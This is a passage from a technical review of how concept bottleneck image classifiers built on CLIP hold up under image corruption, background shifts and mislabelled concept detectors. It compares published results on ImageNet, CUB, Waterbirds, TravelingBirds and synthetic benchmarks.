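| JPEG compression | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Covered patch | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average of all ten | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For the two models with text-based concepts, the rescaled cosine almost equals the rank correlation. Rescaling therefore removes most of the apparent jump from a mild change in the embedding to a scrambled concept layer, and only DCBM shows a consistent further loss. The calculation is rough because the value of 0.47 comes from a different photograph collection, and Levi and Gilboa used a network related to the one in Zhang and colleagues' study, not the same one. With b = 0.3, the rescaled average would be 0.60,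 and the concept layer could account for more of the damage. The formula also assumes that corruption does not push all images in one shared direction, but heavy noise probably does.

Even a well-calibrated cosine would be a poor measure of whether the class is still recognisable. In Zhang and colleagues' own results for DCBM, the cosine at severity 5 was 0.81 for both the covered patch on ImageNet and the grid of lost pixels on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 70% to 47% on ImageNet and from 95% to 23% on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

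Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, explain why this happens, using the same version of CLIP. The similarity of two embeddings reflects everything in the pictures, including background and style, so a photograph of a cat can lie closer to one of a dog than to another cat. With one labelled photograph of each animal, they classified only 84.2% of cats and dogs correctly, but with sixteen of each they reached 99.7%. The information about the class lies along particular directions, which a classifier can find when it has enough examples. A corruption that turns the embedding slightly in those directions could therefore harm classification more than one that turns it a long way in others.

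### Does the concept layer add to the loss?

A more direct test is to give the same corrupted embeddings to a classifier without concepts. Zhang and colleagues did this with a linear probe and a zero-shot classifier. At severity 3, averaged over the ten corruptions, the clean and corrupted accuracies and the drops between them were:

| Model | ImageNet | Drop | CUB | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8% → 45.1% | 24.7 | 75.8% → 35.1% | 40.7 |
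| Label-free | 75.5% → 53.2% | 22.3 | 75.1% → 39.7% | 35.4 |
| Post-hoc | 72.0% → 49.7% | 22.3 | 77.7% → 50.8% | 26.9 |
| Linear probe | 79.7% → 56.7% | 23.0 | 81.4% → 59.1% | 22.3 |
| Zero-shot | 68.3% → 50.7% | 17.6 | 55.4% → 41.0% | 14.4 |

On ImageNet, the concept layer adds almost nothing to the drop in accuracy. The probe, which uses no concepts, loses 23.0 points, while two of the concept models lose slightly less and DCBM loses 1.7 points more. This is expected with large concept banks, because a head on 4,589 concept scores can compute nearly anything that a probe can. The damage must already be in the embedding, at least for classifiers trained on clean images. A classifier trained on noisy images might still recover information that these do not.

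On CUB, the concept models lose between 4.6 and 18.4 points more than the probe. The post-hoc model has the smallest bank, with 112 concepts, and loses the least, while DCBM has 1,024 and loses the most, so bank size cannot be the whole explanation.

One likely cause is the small training set. The CUB heads were trained on 5,394 photographs of 200 species, about 27 per species, while the ImageNet heads were trained on more than a million. With so few examples and so many scores, a head can fit patterns that hold only in the clean training images.

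Standardising may make this worse, even though it does no harm by itself. CLIP represents birds similarly, so many concept scores vary little between clean images of birds. A classifier needs large weights to use such small differences, and the penalty on weights during training normally discourages this. Dividing the scores by their small spread enlarges the differences, so the classifier can use them without large weights, but noise can then swamp them. The post-hoc model for birds may suffer less because it learned its concept directions from labelled attributes, so each direction follows a real difference between birds. Zhang and colleagues did not test these causes separately, and they note that their measurements do not show how much of the accuracy loss comes from each stage.

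The results of Choi and colleagues point the same way, though less clearly. They averaged fifteen corruptions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at severity 2, using a larger CLIP model that had extra training against adversarial attacks. They avoided severity 5 because it damaged the backbone too much for their method of updating deployed models, which relies on the backbone's guesses. For the tissue slides of Camelyon17, they used a backbone trained on medical images. Before any updating, accuracy averaged over the classes changed as follows:

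| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | 92.6% → 82.6% | 66.0% → 51.5% | 89.1% → 89.7% |
| Label-free | 95.2% → 81.2% | 68.4% → 52.2% | 94.2% → 91.8% |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 96.3% → 89.8% | 83.9% → 72.3% | 97.0% → 95.0% |
| Linear probe | 93.3% → 84.1% | 66.7% → 55.3% | 92.1% → 93.7% |
| Zero-shot | 91.2% → 66.7% | 62.7% → 51.9% | 77.7% → 84.6% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the post-hoc model lost 0.8 and 3.1 points more than the probe, and the label-free model lost nearly 5 points more on both. Yeh and colleagues' method did about as well as the probe or better. But it optimises accuracy and does not guarantee concepts with clear names, so it may gain robustness by making explanations less readable. The probe is also an uncertain baseline here because its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was unexpectedly low.

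The post-hoc model lost nothing on the tissue slides, but the slides from the new hospital were probably easier, so its concepts may not withstand a change of stain as well as this result suggests. The zero-shot classifier gained almost 7 points on the new slides, although it had not been trained on slides from the three training hospitals. The result also depended on the backbone. With MedCLIP, which was trained on chest x-rays, the post-hoc model lost 9.6 points between the same hospitals, the label-free model 12.9 and the probe 11.5.

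In one of Choi and colleagues' experiments, a post-hoc concept model held up clearly better than the probe, but the result is weak evidence. They added heavy Gaussian noise to photographs of cats and dogs that also had unfamiliar backgrounds. The concept model fell from 97.9% to 89.0% and the probe from 97.2% to 83.5%. But in their main results, with the same backgrounds and no noise, the two models scored only 84.5% and 80.4%. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so the two sets of runs probably differ in some other way.

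### Dropping the concepts that move most

An engineer who expects noise can prepare for it before freezing the model. Zhang and colleagues corrupted the training images and measured how far each concept's raw score moved. Their shift score for concept k is

d_k = average of | score_k(corrupted image) − score_k(clean image) |

where the average runs over the images, the ten corruptions and the five severities. Most concepts in DCBM's ImageNet bank have a shift near 0.05, while the most fragile reach about 0.12. The researchers deleted the concepts with the highest shifts, trained a new head on clean images and chose the number of concepts that gave the best accuracy on corrupted training images.

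The table gives the gain in percentage points on corrupted test images at severity 3. For the last column, they left one corruption out when ranking the concepts, tested on that corruption, and repeated this for all ten:

| Model and dataset | Concepts kept | Gain | Gain on a left-out corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 1,200 of 2,048 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Label-free, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
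| Post-hoc, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| DCBM, CUB | 256 of 1,024 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Label-free, CUB | 206 of 329 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Post-hoc, CUB | 84 of 112 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.5 points, except for the post-hoc model on CUB, where it fell by 1.6. Random subsets of the same sizes did worse than the full bank in every case, so the gains come from the choice of concepts. Results on the left-out corruptions suggest that the ranking also holds for corruptions the engineer did not foresee, provided it is built from varied ones. Rankings built from a single corruption agreed much less with the overall ranking (correlations of 0.65 to 0.71).

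Pruning helped DCBM on CUB the most, cutting its drop under corruption from 40.7 points to about 31. Before pruning, this model's drop had exceeded the probe's by the largest margin. Pruning changed neither the backbone nor the remaining concept directions, so the recovered points must have been lost through the fragile concepts and the weights on them. The pruned model still reached only 44.6% on corrupted bird images, compared with 59.1% for the probe.

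In DCBM, whose concepts are image crops, many fragile concepts can be traced to small, thin crops, which CLIP enlarges into blurry pictures before embedding them. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the crops behind robust concepts to 16 pixels on the short side and embedded them again, the typical shift rose from 0.044 to 0.106. With a bank of 200 concepts on ImageNet, choosing the largest crops, which requires no corrupted images, achieved about half of the shift score's advantage over random choice. Pruning the 2,048 concepts to a smaller number also beat building a bank of that smaller size from scratch, by 5.6 to 12.9 points on corrupted images.

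The shift score can rank a useless detector as the most robust concept in the bank, because a detector that gave every picture the same score would have a shift of zero. Dividing d_k by the concept's clean spread would correct this, because a constant detector has no spread. Zhang and colleagues used that version only for the post-hoc model on CUB, whose detectors have no common scale.

Pruning also has drawbacks beyond the loss of clean accuracy. The engineer needs the labelled training data and must train a new head for every bank size considered. Switching off the fragile concepts in the deployed head without retraining made accuracy collapse, because the head's weights had been fitted to the full bank. The post-hoc bird model also drops 28 of its 112 attributes, so users can no longer inspect or correct them.

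### Concepts as cones

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) makes a more radical change by replacing the inner product. It places images and concepts in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the available room grows exponentially with distance from a central point. This suits concepts that branch into more specific ones, such as "animal", which lies near the centre, and "dog", which lies farther out among many other kinds of animal.

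Each concept has a cone that opens away from the centre, and general concepts have wider cones. The model measures the angle φ between the image and the axis of the cone and compares it with the cone's half-angle ω. The concept score is

a = max(0, η − φ/ω)

where η is a fixed number that sets how far from the axis an image may lie and still count. Suppose ω is 40 degrees and η is 1.2. An image at 30 degrees gets a score of 1.2 − 0.75 = 0.45. If noise moves it to 36 degrees, the score falls to 0.3 but the concept stays active. Only beyond 48 degrees does the score become zero. An image deep inside a cone can therefore move a good deal before the concept disappears from its explanation.

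Uyterlinde and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with fifteen corruptions, comparing the hyperbolic model with a label-free model. They kept only the label-free model's highest scores so that both models had the same average number of active concepts. They then measured the overlap between the concepts active in the clean and corrupted versions of each image. At the lowest severity, the label-free model's overlap fell to about 0.3 under noise, and the hyperbolic model's overlap, averaged across corruptions, was about 0.3 higher than the label-free model's average. The hyperbolic model's overlap stayed above 0.7 even at severity 5. It also classified images more accurately than the label-free model under 13 of the 15 corruptions.

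The stability figures probably make the hyperbolic model look somewhat better than it is. A broad concept such as "animal" has a wide cone and stays active for almost any picture of an animal, which raises the overlap without helping to tell a cat from a dog. The researchers removed roughly the most general fifth of the concepts, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. They also acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate the effect of the curved space from that of the new scoring rule.

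This design cannot repair an existing model built on ordinary CLIP. CLIP's embeddings all have the same length, so they would lie at the same distance from the centre, and general and specific concepts would get equally wide cones. The engineer needs a backbone trained in hyperbolic space, and this study's was trained on 20 million images, compared with 400 million for OpenAI's CLIP. With the same amount of training data, the hyperbolic model reached 58.1% accuracy on ImageNet and a label-free model 55.3%, but a label-free model on OpenAI's CLIP reached 73.8%. On clean bird photographs, where the classes differ in small details such as wing colour, the hyperbolic model reached 45.3% and the label-free model on OpenAI's CLIP 55.0%. Switching from OpenAI's CLIP would therefore lower accuracy on clean ImageNet images by about 16 points, more than the roughly 10 points that Zhang and colleagues'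 label-free model lost under the mildest motion blur.

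## Changes in which concepts appear: when the learned weights mislead

A frozen model can fail even when every concept score is correct, because weights learned from one mix of concepts can give the wrong answer for another.

### Water and webbed feet

Suppose a model separates waterbirds from landbirds with two concepts, "water" and "webbed feet". Each score is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The head gives water a weight of 2 and webbed feet a weight of 0.5, and it predicts "waterbird" when the weighted sum is positive. In the source data, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land.

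| Image | In the source? | Water | Webbed feet | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | yes | +1 | +1 | +2.5 | waterbird |
| Landbird on land | yes | −1 | −1 | −2.5 | landbird |
| Waterbird on land | no | −1 | +1 | −1.5 | landbird |
| Landbird on water | no | +1 | −1 | +1.5 | waterbird |

The model classifies every training image correctly and both new combinations wrongly. For the waterbird on land, both detectors are right, since the picture contains no water and the feet are webbed. The weights cause the error because the missing water counts four times as much as the feet. If the head gave water a weight of 0.5 and feet a weight of 2, the same scores would give the right label in all four rows.

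Water and webbed feet always agree in the source, so any two weights with a positive sum fit every training image, and the labels cannot determine which pair is better. The choice depends on how much the scores vary from picture to picture. A lake can fill half a photograph, while feet are small and often hidden, so the feet score is likely to be noisier. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that +1 and −1 are only averages, with each score varying around them independently, following a normal distribution. The best weight for a score is then 2 divided by its variance, so variances of 1 for water and 4 for feet give the weights in the example. The penalty that keeps a head short enough to read can shift the weights further toward water, because it tends to drop a noisy score when a steadier one carries the same information.

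A few exceptions in the training data may not be enough to correct this. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of source images and the feet detector is right in 80%, with independent errors. For a score that agrees with the class in a fraction p of images, the best weight is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.94 for the background and 1.39 for the feet. A waterbird on land with correctly detected feet then scores −2.94 + 1.39 = −1.55, and the model again classifies it as a landbird. More training data of the same kind would not help, because following the background is the most accurate rule for the source. The feet outweigh the background only if the feet detector is right more than 95% of the time.

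### Backgrounds swapped and backgrounds removed

Choi and colleagues measured this failure on two datasets, with the same CLIP network as the backbone for every model.

- **Waterbirds** consists of birds cut out of CUB photographs and pasted onto landscapes. Every source bird is on its usual background, and the 2,897 target images have the backgrounds swapped.
- **MetaShift** consists of photographs of cats and dogs. Source cats always appear with a sofa or a bed, and source dogs with a bench or a bike. In the 541 target images, both animals appear with a shelf.

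The table gives each model's accuracy before any updating, averaged over the two classes:

| Model | Waterbirds, source | Waterbirds, target | MetaShift, source | MetaShift, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | 97.8% | 32.0% | 97.9% | 84.5% |
| Label-free | 98.8% | 46.2% | 98.0% | 83.7% |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 98.8% | 45.0% | 97.2% | 90.5% |
| Linear probe | 97.4% | 54.1% | 97.3% | 80.4% |
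| Zero-shot | 82.6% | 61.1% | 95.7% | 94.7% |

Random guessing would score 50% on either task, so a score of 32% means that the post-hoc model was using information that favored the wrong class. In the Waterbirds target, every bird appears against the background associated with the other class, so the model's answer matched the background about 68% of the time. Its weights are consistent with this reading, since land-related concepts contributed most to "landbird" and water-related concepts to "waterbird".

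The background also misled the models without concepts. The zero-shot classifier learned nothing from the source images, so its loss of about 22 points must come from the backbone and the class names. The word "waterbird" itself suggests water. The linear probe lost about 43 points and the post-hoc model about 66. Weights learned from the source seem to account for about 22 more points, and the post-hoc concept layer for about another 22. This division is rough because the three classifiers differ in more than one respect. The other two concept models lost about ten points more than the probe, so a concept layer does not always add that much to the loss.

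Including the right concepts in the bank does not ensure that the head will give them much weight. The label-free model's bank, built from GPT-3's answers about each class, probably contained features of birds, but the model still scored below 50% on the target. We would expect such a score if the head had put most of its weight on the surroundings.

On MetaShift, the losses were much smaller, and all three concept models did better than the linear probe. The target there removes the familiar context without substituting the other class's. In the two-score example, this is like setting the water score to 0, which narrows a waterbird's margin to +0.5 but still gives the right label. But a shelf is not entirely neutral. The concepts that contributed most to "cat" in the post-hoc model were household objects, and a shelf probably resembles a bed more than a bike. That would push some dogs towards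 "cat", and nearly all of the model's loss did fall on one of the two classes.

MetaShift also shows that the backbone can still work when the learned weights fail. The zero-shot classifier lost only 1 point, so the embeddings still separated cats from dogs. The probe used the same embeddings but lost 17 points because it had learned to rely on the furniture.

### How the swapped test differs from the original Waterbirds

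Choi and colleagues used a harsher version of Waterbirds than the original 2020 benchmark, in which every training bird is on its usual background and every target bird is on the other one. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes the original as combining two kinds of bird with two backgrounds, which gives four groups. About 95% of the original's training birds are on their usual background, and a model can learn from the 5% that are not. Its test images include both matched and mismatched birds, so *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) can compare accuracy across the groups.

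The choice of test set alone greatly changes the reported accuracy. A model that always follows the background scores 0% on the swapped target, but 50% on a test with equal numbers of all four combinations. The post-hoc model's 97.8% and 32.0% would average to about 65% on such a test, making the same frozen model's failure look much less severe.

Exceptions in the training data also affect accuracy, at least for an ordinary network. In *AIM*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) trained ConvNeXt-tiny, a small image classifier without concepts, on both versions. Its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 81.6% when 5% of the training images were exceptions and 39.6% when none were. Few real datasets have a correlation with no exceptions, so the swapped version is better treated as a stress test than as a prediction of how much accuracy a deployed model would lose.

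### TravelingBirds, where concepts helped

An older experiment had the opposite result. In 2020, Koh and colleagues built the TravelingBirds dataset, also by pasting CUB birds onto new backgrounds. They kept all 200 species and randomly assigned each one its own category of place for training. They shuffled the assignments for the test, so a black-billed cuckoo that had always appeared on a forest path might now appear in a coffee shop.

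They trained an ordinary network and three bottleneck models that used the 112 bird attributes. Two of the bottlenecks were the joint and sequential versions. The third, the independent version, trained its head on the recorded attributes instead of the predicted ones. The table sets their errors beside those of the same designs on ordinary CUB photographs:

| Model | Species errors, ordinary CUB | Species errors, TravelingBirds | Attribute errors, ordinary CUB | Attribute errors, TravelingBirds |
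|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The ordinary network had the lowest error rate of the four models on ordinary photographs and the highest on TravelingBirds, where the bottleneck models' error rates were 13 to 15 percentage points lower. Comparing the columns does not show exactly how much the shift increased error, because the researchers trained separate models for each dataset.

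Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to species sharing attributes. If 40 species have black wings, the "black wing" detector is trained on black wings against 40 kinds of background, so no single background predicts them well. Each species, however, appears against only one kind of background, so a network that predicts species directly from pixels can use the background as a shortcut.

This makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not remove it. In the training data, the place determines the species, and every bird of a species has the same recorded attributes, so a detector could predict all 112 attributes from the background alone by memorising 200 places. Attribute errors roughly doubled, from about three or four per bird to about eight, which suggests that the detectors did learn some of this shortcut.

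### Why the two experiments disagree

The bank for TravelingBirds named only features of birds, while the post-hoc bank for Waterbirds had nature, colour and texture concepts but none for birds. When the backgrounds changed, the TravelingBirds concepts could still describe the features that each species shared across both datasets. The Waterbirds concepts mostly captured the changed backgrounds, although the colour and texture scores may have picked up some plumage, which would help to explain why accuracy did not fall to zero.

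The choice of concepts most likely explains why only one of the two models beat the model it was compared with. Fixing the banks cannot explain it, because both stayed fixed after training. Koh and colleagues warned that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

The two experiments also differ in other ways. Koh and colleagues trained their detectors on labelled birds and adjusted the whole network to a task with 200 classes, while Choi and colleagues kept CLIP frozen, learned concept directions from separate images, and used a task with two classes. A cleaner comparison would change only the concepts.

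Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, ran such a comparison on Waterbirds. They started with 533 concepts and let a model select about ten per class. They then sorted the selected concepts by hand into two kinds. "Hooked seabird beak" and "duck-like body" counted as bird concepts, while "harbor", "lake" and a few textures counted as background. Finally, they retrained the head on one kind at a time. The training data had no mismatched birds, but the test included all four combinations. Averaging the two matched and the two mismatched groups in their results for a linear head gives:

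| Concepts available to the head | Usual backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and background | 94% | 42% | 68% |
| Bird only | 88% | 55% | 72% |
| Background only | 93% | 32% | 63% |

Changing only the concepts moved accuracy on swapped backgrounds by 22 points. The background-only result almost equals the 32.0% that Choi and colleagues found with their bank. The closeness is partly luck, since the banks and training methods differ, but both results suggest the same cause. The first row also supports the reading of the label-free result, since the head scored below 50% on the swapped birds even though it could choose useful bird concepts as well as background ones.

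The shape of the head mattered less than the choice of concepts. Bénard and colleagues also tested their own head, which replaces each weight with a curve, so a score can have a sharp effect once it passes a threshold. On swapped backgrounds, it reached 46% with both kinds of concept together, 55% with bird concepts alone and 35% with background concepts alone.

An engineer who looked only at source accuracy would have chosen the bank of background concepts, which scored 93% on familiar images, over the bank of bird concepts, which scored 88%. But the bird concepts worked better after the shift.

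A bank of bird concepts did clearly better than a bank of backgrounds, but it did not make the model ignore the background. With the bird concepts, accuracy was 55%, which is close to guessing on a two-class task, and the model labeled only 35% of the waterbirds on land correctly. These results do not support Bénard and colleagues' conclusion that bird concepts are sufficient for robust classification.

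### Newer tests of the bird-attribute bank

Results since 2025 suggest two limits on what TravelingBirds showed. The first is that the bottlenecks' 2020 lead of 13 to 15 points over an ordinary network cannot be assumed to hold for current models. In 2025, Alshami and colleagues tested ConvNeXt-tiny on TravelingBirds without any concepts, and its error rate was 40.5%, lower than that of the best 2020 bottleneck. They then added a component that learns, from the species labels alone, to mask out most of the network's internal image map. With about a quarter of the map left, the error rate fell to 22.6%. A model can therefore learn to ignore much of the background without named concepts. These figures do not show whether adding bird attributes would reduce errors further on the same network.

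The other limit concerns the detectors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, trained several models with the 112 bird attributes on ordinary CUB photographs and tested them on birds with replaced backgrounds. One of their tests used random scenes and another plain black. Four of the models gave these accuracies:

| Model | Ordinary CUB | Random scenes | Black background |
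|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with graded scores | 74.2% | 59.0% | 59.1% |
| Bottleneck with yes-or-no scores | 72.5% | 56.2% | 56.1% |
| Concept embedding model | 79.0% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Cai and colleagues' model | 79.8% | 64.1% | 65.0% |

A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, which lets more information through. Cai and colleagues' model adds training to separate the concepts from irrelevant features such as the background. It was the most accurate model in every column, but its accuracy fell by 15.7 points on random scenes, about as much as that of the simple bottleneck with graded scores (15.2). It already had most of its lead over that bottleneck on ordinary photographs.

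Accuracy was about as low on black backgrounds as on random scenes, even though a black background cannot suggest a wrong species the way a beach or a forest can. The models therefore seem to have suffered mainly from losing the usual surroundings, or from traces left by cutting out the birds, and less from being misled by the new scenes. TravelingBirds (2020), by contrast, tied each species to an artificial background in training and broke that tie at test time. Cai and colleagues did not test a model without concepts, so their results cannot show whether it would have lost more or less accuracy than the bottlenecks.

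A concept bank can name only parts of the bird and still depend on the background. The two-score example assumed that the "webbed feet" detector responds to feet. *CBM-Bench*, a test suite published in November 2026 by Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, gives reason to doubt such assumptions. It measured how much of the evidence for a concept comes from the part of the image the concept names, and found that models can predict concepts accurately while drawing much of that evidence from elsewhere in the image.

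## Concept detectors that do not measure what they are named after

A concept's name plays no part in computing the label, so a model can be accurate while its names are wrong. Suppose an engineer swaps the names of the two directions in the cockatoo and egret model from the first section before training the head. The score now called "long neck" still measures the crest, so training gives it the weight of 2 for "cockatoo" that the crest score had before. Every label stays the same on both source and target images, but the explanation now attributes "cockatoo" to a long neck. If a user sees no long neck in a cockatoo image and sets that score to 0, this removes the evidence of the crest, and the label changes to "egret".

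Another mistake can also reduce accuracy. If every duck in the source data is on a pond, training still finds weights that work for a "webbed feet" detector that actually responds to water. Swapping the names did not reduce accuracy because each score kept its relation to the class, but the water detector's score loses that relation when a duck is on a lawn.

In both cases the head compensates for a wrong detector, which hides the mistake before deployment. Researchers have tested this directly. The claim that a later shift breaks the compensation and lowers accuracy is mostly an inference, supported by a theoretical example and tests of concept scores.

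### Why random directions can classify well

In the extreme case, the directions in a concept bank mean nothing. Take an embedding of two numbers, (1, 0.5), and two arbitrary directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The embedding's scores along these directions are 1.0 and 0.5. Multiplying each score by its direction and adding the results recovers (1, 0.5), so the scores contain all the information in the embedding. A head can absorb this step into its weights and classify as if there were no bottleneck.

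Schmalwasser and colleagues use the same step in their proof about random directions. For embeddings in a flat subspace of m dimensions, φ(x) = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and the columns of U span the subspace. A bank P of K random directions produces the scores c = PUz. If K is at least m, the matrix PU almost certainly has a left inverse, written (PU)⁺, and a suitable head is

h(c) = W₀ U (PU)⁺ c

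where W₀ holds the weights of the original classifier. The head rebuilds the embedding and then classifies it. If the embeddings lie on a curved surface instead, the number of random directions needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, but only with the logarithm of the embedding's length. Recovering the embedding may then require a nonlinear head, so this version says less about the linear heads in common use.

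Schmalwasser and colleagues tested bottlenecks made of random directions on CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a synthetic dataset. They froze the directions and trained only a linear head. As the number of directions grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Using named concepts gave only marginally higher accuracy than using the same number of random directions. Accuracy is therefore no evidence that detectors measure the concepts they are named after, although they still might.

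### Learning a direction from the wrong images

A post-hoc model often learns its concepts from a separate image collection. "Striped" may look different there, on fabrics for example, from how it looks on the animals in the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a known bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

J_task ≤ J_aux + ½ d + Ω + λ

J_task is the detectors' average absolute error on the task images, and J_aux is their error on the dataset they were trained on. The divergence d measures how easily a classifier can tell the two sets of embeddings apart. Ω accounts for the limited number of samples, and λ is the smallest combined error that any single detector could reach on both sets.

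The paper estimates d by training a linear classifier to predict which set an embedding came from and computing 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. If the classifier does no better than chance, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it errs on 5% of images, d is 1.8 and the d/2 term in the bound is 0.9. The bound is then almost uninformative, because the error of a score between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. The paper also treats λ as negligible on the grounds that the concept means the same thing in both sets, but a shared meaning does not guarantee that one linear direction fits both the fabrics and the animals.

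The estimate is more useful for ranking image collections. Its correlation with the change in detector error was above 0.9 across pairs of synthetic image sets, and above 0.85 between CUB and Broden, a general collection of labelled textures, objects and parts. An engineer can compute it without concept labels for the task images.

### Why consistent labelling errors do harm

The alternative is to learn the directions from the task images themselves, using concept labels from a vision-language model. These labels contain errors, but their number matters less than their pattern. For common training losses, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a detector learned from faulty labels is also the best one for the true labels if

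average of (faulty label − true label) × φ(x) = 0

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of images showing a boat on water, a boat on land, empty water and empty land. A labeller that answers "boat" whenever there is water is right half the time. Its errors are systematic, since it labels all the empty water "boat" and misses every boat on land, so the detector that best fits its labels detects water.

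Suppose the labeller instead flips a random quarter of the correct labels. Images with boats then have an average label of 0.75 and images without boats 0.25, whether or not there is water. The best linear score still depends only on the boat. These errors are still correlated with the embedding, because a flip can only lower the label of a boat image and raise that of any other image. In this example, however, the errors move the scores towards 0.5 without changing the direction, and a cut-off at 0.5 still separates images with boats from those without.

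### A perfect head on faulty detectors

To test both problems, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset in which the true concepts are known. Each task image shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square, and the combinations form 36 classes. They trained the backbone on images with several objects and froze it. They then learned the detectors in eight ways and compared two heads. One was trained on the detectors' scores. The other applied the true rule from concepts to classes, so it could not compensate for detector errors.

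| Images and labels used for the detectors | Concept accuracy, own data | Concept accuracy, task | Trained head | True-rule head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Dissimilar images, such as abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |
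| Task images, 25% of labels flipped | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, CLIP labels | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, DINOv3 labels | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, Grounding DINO labels | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

In the last four rows, the first column measures agreement with the training labels, including their errors. The detectors trained on dissimilar images passed both checks an engineer would normally make, with 98% on their own data and 100% for the finished model. Applying the true rule to these detectors' outputs gave the right class only 21% of the time.

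Concept accuracy on the task can also be misleading. Training on labels from Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects matching a phrase, gave 85% concept accuracy but only 4% class accuracy with the true rule, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present. Because most concepts are absent from any one image, a detector that seldom responds is usually right but still useless for identifying the class. The second row shows the opposite pattern. Its directions were almost the same as the reference directions (cosine 0.97), so its low concept accuracy of 70% probably reflects a misplaced cut-off between "present" and "absent".

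The proposed measures of faulty labelling also work poorly in this case. Grounding DINO ranks as the best of the three labellers by average correlation between labelling errors and embeddings (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), but it did worst with the true rule. The cosine with the reference direction is no more reliable, since detectors trained on randomly flipped labels had a cosine of only 0.02 yet identified 98% of concepts correctly.

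*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used a similar test on another controlled task. A head with the true rule reached 33.8%, and a training method designed to make the detectors more reliable raised this to 48–56%.

The Elements experiment used the same kind of images in training and testing for both heads, so the 21% does not predict accuracy under a shift after deployment. A true-rule head is closest to the independent bottleneck of Koh and colleagues, in which the head cannot adjust to the detectors' mistakes because it is not trained on their scores. Most other designs do train the head on those scores.

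### How new combinations can break the compensation

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the compensation does fail. A model must predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. Its concepts are meant to be the digits' values, but it is trained without concept labels. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, never even–odd.

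The model can reach perfect training accuracy by scoring each digit 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtracting the second score from the first. The result is 0 for 4 and 2, 0 for 5 and 3, and 1 for 5 and 2, all correct. For 2 and 5 it is −1, which is neither of the possible answers. The scores do not represent the intended concepts, and the learned rule works only for the combinations in the training data.

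Changing only the rule would repair this model, because the two scores still show which digits are odd. A head that checks whether the scores differ would be right for every pair. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) adds that concept labels do not remove the problem entirely, since a model can predict its concepts accurately and still learn the wrong rule.

### A blue jay with a yellow crown

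New combinations of concepts can also expose a detector that relies on concepts usually occurring together. If every blue jay in the source data has a blue crown, a "blue crown" detector can succeed by recognising blue jays. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) separates attributes from species with 38,400 synthetic images, each showing a bird of a known species with one attribute changed.

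Ordinary prompting often failed, because the image generator drew a normal blue jay when prompted for one with a yellow crown. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images from the same starting noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. Early in the process, they averaged the generator's steps for the two images wherever they were similar. They then reduced the averaging and discarded the second image. A question-answering model checked 500 images for each pairing of species and attribute, and the researchers kept the best 50. After volunteers checked these further, 768 pairings remained, covering 33 species and 32 attributes. The volunteers judged 98.9% of the attribute labels correct.

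They tested models trained on ordinary CUB photographs, using the 17 changed attributes that also belong to the usual bank of 112:

| Model | Concept accuracy, ordinary CUB | New attribute reported | Removed attribute still reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 96.7% | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 96.9% | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Separate network per concept | 79.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
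| Concept embedding model | 81.3% | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| Human volunteers | 82.5% | 94.0% | 3.2% |

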